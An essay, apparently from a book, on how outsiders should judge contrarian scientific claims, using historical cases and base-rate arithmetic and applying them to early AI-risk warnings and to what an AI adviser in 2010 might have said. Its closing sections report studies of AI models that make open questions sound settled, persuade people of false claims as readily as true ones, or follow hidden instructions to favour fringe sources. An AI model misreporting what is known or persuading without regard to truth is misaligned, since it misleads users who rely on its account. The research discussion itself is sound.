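In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Most specialists blamed acid and stress. Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach. Antibiotics turned out to cure patients, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005. The philosopher Huw Price mentions them in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) and asks whether they should have had to put up with being laughed at first.

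Price also admits that history contains far more fringe proposals that later events never vindicated. Few people remember those, so someone who learns about dissent from famous cases will overestimate how often dissenters are right. One more success would barely change the odds for the next group with an alarming theory. Suppose historians had checked 200 alarms that experts rejected and found that one was right. If the early advocates of AI risk also proved right, the count would be 2 in 201, or about 1%.

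The record also leaves out some correct dissenters. A few must have given up before anyone checked their claims, and others warned of accidents that people then took care to avoid. These dissenters are very unlikely to outnumber the cranks.

### Six minorities and what became of them

| Case | Who dissented | What settled the matter | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, from 1912 | Surveys of the ocean floor showed that he was right about the movement | About 55 years |
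| Bacteria and ulcers | Marshall and Warren, from 1982 | Antibiotics cured patients, so they were right | About 12 years |
| Cold fusion | The electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, from 1989 | Failed attempts to reproduce the result persuaded most physicists that it was wrong | Months, though a small field still disputes the verdict |
| Denial that HIV causes AIDS | Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist, from 1987 | Studies of infected patients, and then drugs against HIV that kept people alive, showed that he was wrong | Under 10 years |
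| *The Population Bomb* | Paul Ehrlich, a biologist, in 1968 | The famines he predicted for the 1970s did not come on anything like that scale | About 10 years |
| Year 2000 computer problem | Programmers, from the 1970s | Nothing did, because companies repaired their software first | Never settled |

Two of the six were clearly right, but that fraction doesn't show how often minorities are right, since only famous cases get onto lists like this. The cases are more useful for seeing what a dispute looks like before it ends. Geologists had a sound objection to Wegener, who could not name a force strong enough to push continents through the ocean floor, but he was right that continents move. Duesberg was wrong even though he belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences and was an expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV.

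Many scientists and officials shared Ehrlich's fear of overpopulation, so he was less isolated than the others. He also can't claim that his warning prevented the disaster, because he wrote that it was already too late to stop a large rise in the world's death rate, and the rate fell.

The warning about the year 2000 computer bug is hard to judge because companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs beforehand. Countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and also had little trouble, but they relied less on computers, and some of their software came from suppliers who had already repaired it. The comparison suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, without showing that the warning was false. If an effort to control AI succeeded, people would have the same argument about whether it had been needed.

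Cold fusion is the hardest of the six to classify. Fleischmann and Pons announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop, and within months most physicists considered the claim discredited. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue in *Gatekeeping* that physicists reached that conclusion too quickly. Many laboratories that failed to reproduce the experiment had never received full instructions, so they were testing their own guesses at how it was done. In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to look again, and a third were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were taking place. Google later paid about 30 researchers to investigate. They reported in 2019 that they had found no sign of the effect, though they thought it too early to rule it out.

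Messinger and his co-authors disclose that some of them work in the field. They think there is probably something new to find, but after 37 years the field still has no experiment that other laboratories accept and can repeat on demand. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) adds that nobody has detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. Messinger and his colleagues count dozens of reports of unusual radiation, but concede that most were sporadic, poorly measured or impossible to reproduce. Wegener's idea took longer than 37 years to gain acceptance, but supporters of any failed theory could make the same comparison during its first few decades.

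### What a low base rate does to a good impression

An outsider who hears a new alarm usually can't wait 55 years to learn whether it is right. Suppose she instead uses a screening test, such as whether the dissenters describe a plausible mechanism and answer objections sensibly. Assume that 1 contrarian alarm in 200 is right, and that the test passes 80% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones.

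Out of 10,000 alarms, 50 are right and 9,950 are wrong. The test passes 40 of the right ones and about 498 of the wrong ones. So an alarm that passes has a 40 in 538 chance of being right, or about 7%. The test has done well, since it has raised the chance fifteenfold, but 93% of the alarms that impress her are still false. In general,

chance that a passing alarm is right = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × w),

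where b is the share of all alarms that are right, r is the share of right alarms that pass, and w is the share of wrong alarms that pass. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Chance that a passing alarm is right |
|---|---|
| No change | 7% |
| 1 alarm in 50 is right | 25% |
| 1 alarm in 1,000 is right | 1.6% |
| The test passes every right alarm | 9% |
| The test passes only 40% of right alarms | 4% |
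| The test passes only 1% of wrong alarms | 29% |
| The test passes 20% of wrong alarms | 2% |

The test already passes most correct alarms, so the main way to improve it is to make it reject more false ones. An outsider should therefore look for features that false alarms seldom have, which rules out cleverness. *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism*, a 2010 LessWrong post, points out that holding an unusual position can signal intelligence, because it takes some subtlety to think of a reason for it. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* describes how very smart people defend odd views at length, others criticise them, and the reader is left not knowing what to think.

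Passing a second test would raise the 7% to 56% if that test were as good as the first and fully independent of it, but independent tests are hard to find. A group that writes well will probably pass both a test of clear explanation and a test of answering critics for the same reason, so passing the second adds much less evidence than passing an independent test would.

Nobody has measured any of these numbers. The 1 in 200 is an assumption, and the true figure depends on what AI risk is being compared with. Every prophecy of the end of the world has failed, though nobody would be here to record one that came true. Engineers' warnings about their own machines have been right far more often. In 2010 a reader could reasonably have judged the Singularity Institute to be closer to the prophets or closer to the engineers, and that choice would have affected her answer more than anything in the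 institute's papers.

### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis thinks an outsider should mostly ignore her own impression. In 2017, while researching catastrophic biological risks, he argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that a person's view on almost any question should follow the balance of opinion among people at least as well placed to judge it. He would give her own conviction no more weight than that of any one of them.

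His basic example concerns two equally able people, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about a tree. After sharing all their reasons, Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. A bystander who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Each is puzzled that the other won't budge, but an outsider can't tell which of them is missing something. The case gets stronger with more people, just as averaging several readings from a bad thermometer is better than trusting one. When the others are experts, Lewis considers the amateur's judgement far less reliable than theirs.

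Lewis expects the amateur to reply that the experts are biased, and he responds by asking, "How are you better?" Economists may have political prejudices, but so do people who read about economics in their spare time, and the economists also know more. Most crackpots have a story about why the establishment ignores them, so having such a story is poor evidence of being right. Lewis thinks people with a reputation for being correct contrarians beat chance but are still usually wrong. He compares them to venture capitalists, who can succeed with a few big wins among many losses.

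The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the long debate about sudden AI take-off, has also warned that each side in a controversy invents a theory of the other side's bias and then fails to examine that theory critically, according to the economics site Econlib (2007). Econlib (2008) quotes him calling the joy of sharing an unusual belief with friends evil and telling readers to "take no pleasure when you and your associates disagree with others". HuffPost's *You May Be a Contrarian* argues that if other people care little about accuracy, this makes a contrarian more likely to be right only if she cares about it more than they do, which contrarians are quick to assume about themselves.

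In *How to Be a Usually Right Contrarian*, Hanson argues that a person can disagree with the majority often and still usually be right. In *Best Case Contrarians*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that contrarians may be unusually good at seeing when everyone is stuck with a bad convention and at finding partners who could help them leave it. That is a skill in choosing projects more than in finding the truth, and the description may fit the founders of a small institute quite well.

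Lewis acknowledges that his rule seems to undermine itself. Few philosophers who study disagreement accept a view as strong as his, so a modest person should defer to them and become less modest. He exempts the rule itself and admits that this is inelegant. He also recognises that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything. So he separates the credence a person reaches from her own reading of the evidence from her credence all things considered. A researcher can think an idea is 80% likely on her own reading, put it at 10% after allowing for everyone who disagrees, and still spend her career on it.

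### The case for trusting the argument

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which also appeared in 2017, argues that people can often predict where experts will fail by looking at what the experts gain from being right. The stock market is hard to beat because anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by correcting it, whereas nobody makes money by correcting a central bank. Yudkowsky had sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he took Japan's growth after a policy change as confirmation. In another example, he treated his wife's winter depression with far more light bulbs than a standard lamp contains, because he could find no research on whether more light would work.

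The light bulbs support him better than the Japanese case does, because there was no expert verdict on them to overrule. In the Japanese case he chose between groups of economists, which is less daring than overruling them all, and one good spell of growth can have many causes. Lewis accepts that a lack of expert opinion is different from experts being wrong. But he replies that an expert in a related field usually knows more than the amateur, and that even biased institutions tend to lean towards the truth. A drug company wants evidence that its drug works, for example, and that evidence is easier to get if the drug does work.

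Yudkowsky also suspects that modesty appeals to people partly because they are anxious about claiming status they haven't earned. He may be right, but Hanson warned against this kind of theory about opponents' motives.

Yudkowsky had proposed a way to find reliable dissenters in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, a 2009 LessWrong post. He suggested asking 10,000 well-educated people about a long list of contrarian views. A few questions whose answers he considered certain would serve as anchors, such as whether atheism is correct and whether the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. People who got the anchors right would presumably be better than other contrarians at judging open questions. If they were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he wrote, he would look into it more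 carefully.

The method works only if the person choosing the anchors is already right about them. Physicists still disagree about many-worlds, and one commenter objected that people who can't follow the mathematics should give more weight to polls of physicists than to their own impressions. Another noted that once people know which answers mark someone as rational, they can give those answers to look rational. One of Yudkowsky's own examples also looks weaker now. He listed the diet writer Gary Taubes among those who had caught experts ignoring their evidence. Taubes later co-founded an organisation that paid for a careful test of his ideas, and in 2016 the researchers reported that cutting carbohydrates had not made people lose fat faster.

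### Testing the methods on AI risk in 2010

A reader following Lewis's rule in 2010 would have deferred to AI researchers, whose main society had just published a panel's sceptical verdict. Going by the more dismissive answers in Alexander Kruel's interviews, she might have put the risk below 1%. By 2016 the median in the larger survey of AI researchers was 5%, and she would have raised her estimate to match. She would have become seriously concerned without having to make any judgement about machine goals, but only after the researchers did. Lewis concedes this delay but thinks it worth accepting, because deference also protects people from waves of mistaken opinion, which are more common.

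That assumes AI researchers were the right people to ask. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Experts on explosives would say no, and the physicists working on the atomic bomb would say yes. He suggests checking whether the two groups have talked, and which way people's views moved afterwards. In 2010 AI researchers and the early advocates had hardly talked. Holden Karnofsky later found that no field had the relevant expertise. Given that finding, a reader who defers to experts would have had little to defer to, and so would have reached a vague answer instead of a confident no.

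Hanson's warnings applied uncomfortably well to LessWrong, whose readers were a group of friends who shared an unusual belief and enjoyed it. They also had a theory of why AI researchers ignored the danger, and the researchers had a theory of why the advocates believed in it. Both theories were partly true, so neither showed which side was right. Hanson's own view was more informative, because he had read Yudkowsky more closely than almost any other critic and was still not convinced.

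The reasoning of *Inadequate Equilibria* would have favoured the advocates, since an AI researcher gained nothing by investigating whether AI was dangerous. But the same is true of almost any remote danger, real or imaginary, so the lack of incentive explains why nobody had looked but does not show whether AI was dangerous.

The clustering method would have misled people. Many of those who agreed with Yudkowsky about AI had learned about many-worlds from the same series of essays. A poll would have found that people with the "correct" answers were unusually worried about AI, but this would mostly have reflected who had read Yudkowsky. He was more cautious about such shortcuts than his proposal suggests. He wrote that "meta should be spice, not meat", meaning that judging people is a poor substitute for judging their arguments. The outside sign that impressed him most was a field ignoring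 its own experimental results for decades, and he said he could not make that complaint about AI.

### Which signs were worth anything?

Three other signs were visible in 2010: no field was responsible for the question, critics rarely answered the argument, and the experts had a stake in the answer. A sign is useful only if it appears more often when dissenters are right than when they are wrong. We can roughly check this against the six older cases.

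| Case | Did a field own the question? | Did critics answer the argument? | Did the experts have a stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk in 2010 | No | Rarely, apart from Hanson | Yes, their careers |
| Continental drift | Yes, geology | Yes, in detail | Yes, their life's work |
| Bacteria and ulcers | Yes, medicine | Partly | Yes, their usual treatments |
| Cold fusion | Partly, as chemists and physicists disputed it | Yes in 1989, seldom afterwards | Yes, some worked on conventional fusion |
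| Denial that HIV causes AIDS | Yes, medicine | Yes, at length | Yes, careers and funding |
| *The Population Bomb* | No, it fell between several fields | Yes, mainly economists | Not much |
| Year 2000 problem | Yes, computing | Few people disputed it | The people raising the alarm did |

An outsider can infer almost nothing about whether experts are wrong from their having a stake in the answer, because experts always have one. Duesberg's supporters emphasized the money to be made from AIDS drugs. Dissenters have stakes too. Consultants earned their living from the year 2000 problem, and the Singularity Institute depended on donors who believed in the danger.

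The missing field is no better as a sign that a minority is right, since it appears in Ehrlich's failed prediction and in neither of the two vindicated cases. Silence from critics is ambiguous, because people ignore arguments they consider already refuted as well as those they haven't understood. Duesberg's critics answered him repeatedly, while the advocates' critics mostly did not answer them, but physicists also stopped answering cold fusion researchers after the first year or so.

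So these signs weakened the experts' dismissal as evidence against AI risk, but they were not evidence that the risk was real. If a considered rejection by experts would normally cut a reader's odds by a factor of ten, she should return to her original odds when she learns that the experts never considered the matter. She would still need a positive reason to go higher.

A better test is whether dissenters can explain why the experts disagree. A contributor to Econlib's *How Confident Should You Be* says that people sometimes send him contrarian articles on climate change. He would be more impressed if they also sent the climatologists' reply and explained what was wrong with it. Supporters of false alarms often fail this test because they haven't read the other side. AI-risk advocates would have done only moderately well on it in 2010. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a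 later forum post, notes that people who predicted a sudden take-off had not addressed many possible arguments for a slow one, and that several readers changed their minds once somebody wrote those arguments down.

Lewis suggests another test: show the argument to competent people and see whether they change their minds. Marshall and Warren did well on this test because any hospital could look for the bacterium, and other doctors soon found it. The early advocates of concern about AI had no comparable evidence to show, because their argument was about machines nobody had built. A careful reader in 2010 could have followed every step of it without finding anything to test.

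### Acting on less than belief

A 7% chance is a poor reason to believe something and can be an excellent reason to do something about it. A precaution is worthwhile when

probability of disaster × loss × share of the risk averted > cost of the precaution.

If the 7% is the chance that the alarm is justified, and a justified alarm means a one in seven chance of catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 1%. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of the world's output and far too low a figure for human extinction, the expected loss is $1 trillion. A research programme that removed one thousandth of the risk would then be worth up to $1 billion. The Singularity Institute's 2009 budget of about half a million dollars would have been worth spending if it removed about one two-millionth of the risk.

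The same 1% does not justify every precaution. If a halt to AI development cost $1 trillion, it would have to remove the entire risk to break even, whereas at a 10% probability it would have to remove a tenth of the risk. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about a halt because they differ on what it would cost or achieve.

The share averted is the least reliable estimate in the calculation. It can be negative, as Dario Amodei pointed out in his 2011 warning about the bomb. If an action increases the danger, a larger possible loss is a stronger reason not to take it.

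### How low should the bar be?

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas of how institutions set their burden of proof according to which mistake is worse. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is much worse than wasting a test. A criminal court leans toward acquittal because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

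His historical case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the booster supplier warned that cold could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected to delaying the launch, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. Even a modest chance that the seals would fail should have been enough to keep the shuttle on the ground.

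Price accuses the journal *Nature* of a similar mistake. In 2023 its editors told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. Price thinks that setting the danger aside requires a much higher standard of proof than examining it, and that the editors had not met that standard. Messinger and colleagues make the same complaint about the official American report of 1989, which found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would provide useful energy. Since cheap clean energy would have been so valuable, they think the question should have been whether there was convincing evidence that nothing interesting was happening.

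This is a good rule for deciding what to investigate, but since nobody can prove a negative, it is hard to know when to stop. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit for a risk to the whole species. Almost nothing falls below that limit. Lewis put the chance that anybody has ever achieved cold fusion at about 1 in 100,000, and the chance that extrasensory perception is real at about 1 in a million, which is still ten times Price's limit.

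Taking a minority seriously can also lead to deaths. In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, invited Duesberg and other dissenters onto an advisory panel about AIDS, and his government was slow to provide drugs against HIV. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths. Reading Duesberg's papers would have taken little effort, but withholding an effective treatment while the argument continued endangered lives, and under the rule that harm would have been reason enough not to do it.

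A low bar works better with a limited budget. In the earlier example, about 11 of every 200 alarms pass the screening test. Investigating them at $10 million each would cost about $110 million, and there would be a four in five chance that the one real danger was among them. That is cheap if the danger is a catastrophe, even though at least ten of the 11 investigations would find nothing.

#### The mugger's offer

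The usual objection to a low bar is that tiny probabilities of vast losses would justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks a woman for five dollars and says that paying will prevent a loss worth $100 billion billion. If she thinks there is even one chance in a million billion that he is telling the truth, the expected benefit is $100,000, so judging by expected benefit, she should pay. If she thinks the chance is smaller, he can offset that by naming a bigger loss.

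Price calls this a reasonable point but replies that people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Both answers were fair in 2023 but would have been much weaker in 2010, when relying on expertise would have meant deferring to the experts who had dismissed the concern.

There are other reasons to refuse the mugger. He can name a large loss as easily as a small one, so his victim should find him less believable as the number grows. She also has no idea whether paying would help. A one in a million billion chance that it prevents the disaster is no more credible than the same chance that it causes one, so the two cancel out. The early advocates had a stronger case than the mugger because they described how the danger would arise, and others could criticize their reasoning. That supports spending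 money to learn more, but it gives much less support to drastic action whose effects nobody can predict.

### Reputation traps

Even when an investigation is cheap, researchers may avoid it to protect their reputations. Price calls a subject a "reputation trap" if it is so disreputable that anyone who approaches it with an open mind loses standing too. Others stay away from the subject and ignore the people who work on it, whatever evidence they have. He thinks the reasoning becomes circular. In his example, scientists ignore new cold fusion results because they consider the subject pseudoscience, but they consider it pseudoscience because early attempts to reproduce it failed, and the new results are meant to challenge that evidence.

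Messinger and colleagues give an example of the trap. In December 1993 Francesco Scaramuzzi, a respected Italian physicist, told colleagues in Rome that new experiments had answered the main criticisms of cold fusion. David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist who was in the audience, recalled that they listened politely and left feeling sad that such a good scientist was still obsessed with the subject. By then an editor at *Nature* had wondered in print whether "a measure of unrestrained mockery" would have finished off cold fusion sooner.

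Goodstein noticed that isolation also makes a field worse. Its members stop criticising one another for fear of helping their enemies, so crackpots flourish. An outsider then sees the crackpots and concludes that other scientists were right to stay away. Career incentives also affect who speaks up. Reason's *Being Right Too Early Is Not a Good Career Move* reports Hanson's argument that someone who takes the standard view steadily gains contacts and better posts, while a contrarian falls behind and may never catch up even if events prove her right. People with good careers therefore have reason to keep quiet, so those who speak up often have little to lose. In 2010 the best-known person warning about AI had no degree and no academic job. Anyone who expected ridicule to silence professors would have predicted this whether the warning was true or false, even though it looked like evidence against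 the warning.

In 2012 Price was planning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees, the astronomer who had once placed believers in the singularity at the edge of the visionary fringe. Price remarked that some of the subjects they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered. The founders intended the centre to lend Cambridge's reputation to the study of neglected dangers until somebody could work out which ones deserved attention.

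The prestige of a minority's supporters can't settle whether it is right, and Price's own experience shows how a sympathetic observer can go wrong. He grants that reputation traps usually serve science well by keeping researchers on productive work. But in 2015 he thought cold fusion was about to escape its trap, largely because an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed to have a reactor that produced useful heat. Teams of physicists had tested it, and a respectable American investor was backing it. Price had a bet with a friend that would win him a free dinner if the device worked, and by then the most he could lose was his half of the bill. Rossi's backers, who had more at stake, were not convinced by the glowing report that ended a year-long trial in 2016, and they refused to pay the $89 million that Rossi said they owed him.

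## Would an AI adviser have passed the early argument on or dismissed it?

Suppose that in 2010 a wealthy programmer is wondering whether to give money to the Singularity Institute. He asks an AI assistant, as fluent as today's but trained only on text available then, whether the institute's warning deserves attention. Jaan Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky faced much the same question in 2011.

The most authoritative document available is the AAAI panel's 2009 interim report, in which the panel calls radical outcomes from AI unlikely. The opposing case is in a few papers, a very long blog and the institute's own website. The assistant's answer depends on how it weighs these sources.

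### Three ways to weigh the same texts

An assistant that ranked sources by authority would tell the programmer that a panel of leading AI researchers had considered a large-scale loss of control and were sceptical. A careful version would add that they wanted more research on how complex systems might behave. But he would learn that the panel had published no reasons for its scepticism only if the assistant also looked for what was missing. Horvitz and Selman report that one of the panel's subgroups even wanted to turn the attention of people like him to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

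If the assistant repeated the view most common in its training text, its answer would depend on how he worded the question. Most text about robots taking over was about films, so a question about robots would get a light-hearted reply. But the institute's supporters had written most of what existed about "Friendly AI", so a question using that phrase might get their view. A minority's view is less likely to come back this way in an established science. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models usually give mainstream answers to technical questions because mainstream science dominates the internet. AI researchers had written so little about this danger that there was hardly a mainstream view to reproduce.

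An assistant that judged the argument on its quality would set out its steps and point out that the panel had answered none of them in print. It would also mention Robin Hanson's long case against a sudden take-off and say that no real machine behaved as the theory predicted. It would probably conclude that the danger deserved study, but be less enthusiastic about the institute. Karnofsky reached much the same view in 2010 without such an assistant.

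That is the best of the three answers, but it requires the assistant to tell a sound argument from one that only reads well. Collins and colleagues asked a range of language models to write up a supposed discovery by the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO of a neutron star, ten times as massive as the Sun, spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 Suns, but only one or two of the models flagged the error. None flagged that LIGO could not have detected such a system. Newer models may do better, but a model that misses errors like these might also write up a claim about a superintelligence that could not exist.

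### Highly cited papers come first

Current systems strongly favor work that is already prominent. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the details and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references for each one from memory. Just over 40% of its roughly 275,000 suggestions matched a real work. About 90% of those works were in the most cited 10% for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

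The suggestions were about as relevant as the authors' own references, so the model was not just naming famous papers at random. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment by the same group, in which the preference persisted after allowing for a paper's age, venue, title length and number of authors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ten newer models. Each model's real references had a median of between 359 and 1,132 citations, while the typical paper in those fields had 50 to 100.

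Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives, presented at a small conference, would have had little chance of appearing on such a list. But an assistant that can search instead of relying on memory could find the paper in seconds, and would then have to decide whether to mention it.

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested that decision separately. They took 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, replaced the author names and dates, and hid the venues and citation counts. They repeatedly gave eleven models from three companies 30 of the papers at random, and each time the model wrote a short piece citing no more than ten. If citations had not favoured particular papers, the twelve most cited would have received 15.6% of them. They received between 23.3% and 30.2%, and every model left some papers uncited although each had appeared about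 30 times.

The models largely favoured the same papers, even across companies, so the programmer would learn less than he might expect by asking a second assistant. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable shared preference, though one of them completed most of that part. The models' choices aren't neutral even with the author's name removed, but Alemohammad and colleagues can't tell whether the models had absorbed the field's citation habits or shared an idea of how a citable paper reads.

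### How AI reviewers treat unusual work

Peer review is closer to the programmer's question, because a reviewer has to decide whether one piece of work deserves attention. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) compares reviewers' scores with a measure of how far a paper later disrupted its field instead of building on earlier work. Human and AI reviewers both tended to give more disruptive papers lower scores. Neither was much good at spotting papers that went on to have a high impact. Given one such paper and one ordinary paper, human reviewers would rank the high-impact one first about 57% of the time, one AI model 60% and another 53%, compared with 50% by chance.

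AI reviewers therefore seem to share a weakness that people already had. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) also notes that the difficulty of recognising exploratory work predates current AI. For example, the researchers who dismissed the institute in 2010 did so without advice from AI.

But AI and human reviews emphasise somewhat different things. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compares human reviews of 1,441 papers with reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The human reviews put more emphasis on novelty and clarity, while the model's put more on empirical rigour and implementation. The model's emphasis would have hurt the early advocates, who had a new idea and no experiments. In a simulation of repeated submission and revision, *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers kept giving low scores to certain human-written papers that human judges considered valuable. The AI reviewers also preferred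 papers written by AI, although *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an analysis in which differences in quality explained a similar apparent preference.

Status can also affect AI reviewers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which language models favoured researchers from highly ranked institutions. An assistant with that bias might have recommended Nick Bostrom's version of the argument, which came from Oxford, and ignored Eliezer Yudkowsky's.

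### Recognising an open question and saying so

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found a fault that would have mattered more to the programmer. He tested whether leading AI systems would recognise 40 questions from newly accepted papers as unstudied. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of them correctly, but in its ordinary answers it said plainly that the question was open only 8% of the time. The answers made the questions sound partly studied and overstated what related papers had established. All six leading systems had a gap of at least 30 percentage points between these two rates, and among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones tended to have larger gaps.

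The danger of advanced AI was an open question in 2010. An assistant with this habit would probably have presented the panel's scepticism as the result of an investigation, even if it would have said, when asked directly, that nobody had published one.

The fault is at least partly fixable. When Zyskind built the answer from the model's separate judgement and checks of the papers it cited, Astra's answers made the open status clear 95% of the time. The programmer could try a cruder version by asking who had replied to Omohundro and what they had said, rather than whether the warning deserved attention.

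The answer also depends on who set up the assistant. Collins and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 about two areas of physics, and it gave mainstream answers. They then gave a second copy ten papers on each area from viXra, an online archive of alternative physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not compare them with mainstream work. Two physicists scored the answers about the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. They gave the standard version between 6 and 10 out of 10 and the altered version mostly zeros. The altered version's answers were just as fluent, and an ordinary user could not have seen its instructions.

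Collins and colleagues argue that scientists learn what not to read by spending years among other scientists, and that language models have no such experience. Knowing what not to read saves physicists from wasting time on viXra, but AI researchers were using the same skill when they ignored the Singularity Institute.

The programmer might also tell the assistant that he didn't trust the panel. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested how three small open models respond to doubt about climate change, vaccines and evolution. Across 135,000 responses, doubt did not generally make the models present settled science as one opinion among several. On climate change, one model used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical, but on vaccines its rebuttals of myths became weaker.

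Firmness is welcome when the evidence is as good as it is on climate change. But the experts were right on all three subjects, so the experiment can't show whether the models were responding to the evidence or only to the expert consensus. If they were responding only to the consensus, they might have been just as firm with a programmer who doubted the panel in 2010.

### An assistant that can win the argument

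A mistaken answer does more damage if it is persuasive. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI made people less confident in conspiracy theories they believed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI can also persuade people to adopt such beliefs.

Whether this kind of tool can tell false fringe views from true ones is a separate question. Costello and his colleagues reported that their AI did not reduce belief in real conspiracies. That is encouraging, but the evidence for those conspiracies had already come out, so the AI only needed to know the accepted account. A true view that experts still reject is a much harder case. An AI that always sided with the accepted account would do well with conspiracy theories, but it would also have talked people out of believing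 in continental drift in 1930, when most experts rejected it.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in Britain how much they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and asked again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by about 8 points, even after choosing their topics and preparing for them.

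The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up.

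Policy questions have no agreed right answer, so the experiments can't show whether AI persuades people more easily of true claims than of false ones. But if false claims work as well as true ones, the programmer can learn very little about who is right from being persuaded. An assistant could have talked him out of his concern or deepened it, depending on whether it started from the panel's view or Yudkowsky's.

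Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from about 13 points to 2. But a donor can give money the same day they are persuaded. In another of the experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Unlike the imaginary donor in 2010, today's donor has the further problem that the company selling the assistant may have an interest in what the assistant tells people about the dangers of AI.

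### What the programmer might have gained

An assistant could also have helped Karnofsky a great deal. He took until 2015 to conclude that the experts had no strong unstated counterarguments. An assistant that could search everything in print might have told him within an hour that it had found no detailed reply from an AI researcher. Experts could still have had good reasons they had never written down, but he would have known what to ask them.

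Software can also summarise scattered research without reducing it to one conclusion. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes using a language model to read research on materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The results showed support shifting from one dominant explanation of how these materials work to several competing ones, and they changed little when the researchers reworded the instructions or used a different model. A similar exercise on AI risk in 2010 would have found very few papers, which would not have shown a consensus that the danger was small.

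The programmer could remove Yudkowsky's name before asking about his argument, whereas a human expert who recognises the source can't easily forget it. The evidence on citations suggests that the assistant would still have its own preferences, but it could not mark the argument down because Yudkowsky lacked a degree.

The 2011 emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn show how much a tireless AI opponent might have added. When Karnofsky described a program that would only predict and report, Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered" and needed a day to work out a reply. Karnofsky then objected that Yudkowsky's stories about badly worded wishes applied only to machines that try to bring something about. Tallinn answered that he was not well versed in the details and hoped to ask Bostrom the following week. He did recall one reason for worry, that a program built only to answer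 questions might have an implicit goal of making its answers come true. An AI assistant could have made that point at once and moved on to Karnofsky's next objection.

It could do so without social risk, because it has no colleagues to impress and no career to protect. The programmer could ask for the strongest case on each side and then for the best reply to each. John Stuart Mill thought people should hear an opinion from someone who believes it, because only a believer will defend it in earnest. The persuasion experiments suggest that a machine can argue very effectively for whatever position it is given, which weakens Mill's reason.

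### Proofs and predictions

An assistant is most useful to a minority when somebody can check the claim. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a German with no university post, published a solution to a problem in number theory that had been open since the time of Gauss. Mathematicians thought his proof had a serious gap, and he died in 1965. In the late 1960s, after others had solved the problem, mathematicians re-examined his proof and found it essentially right.

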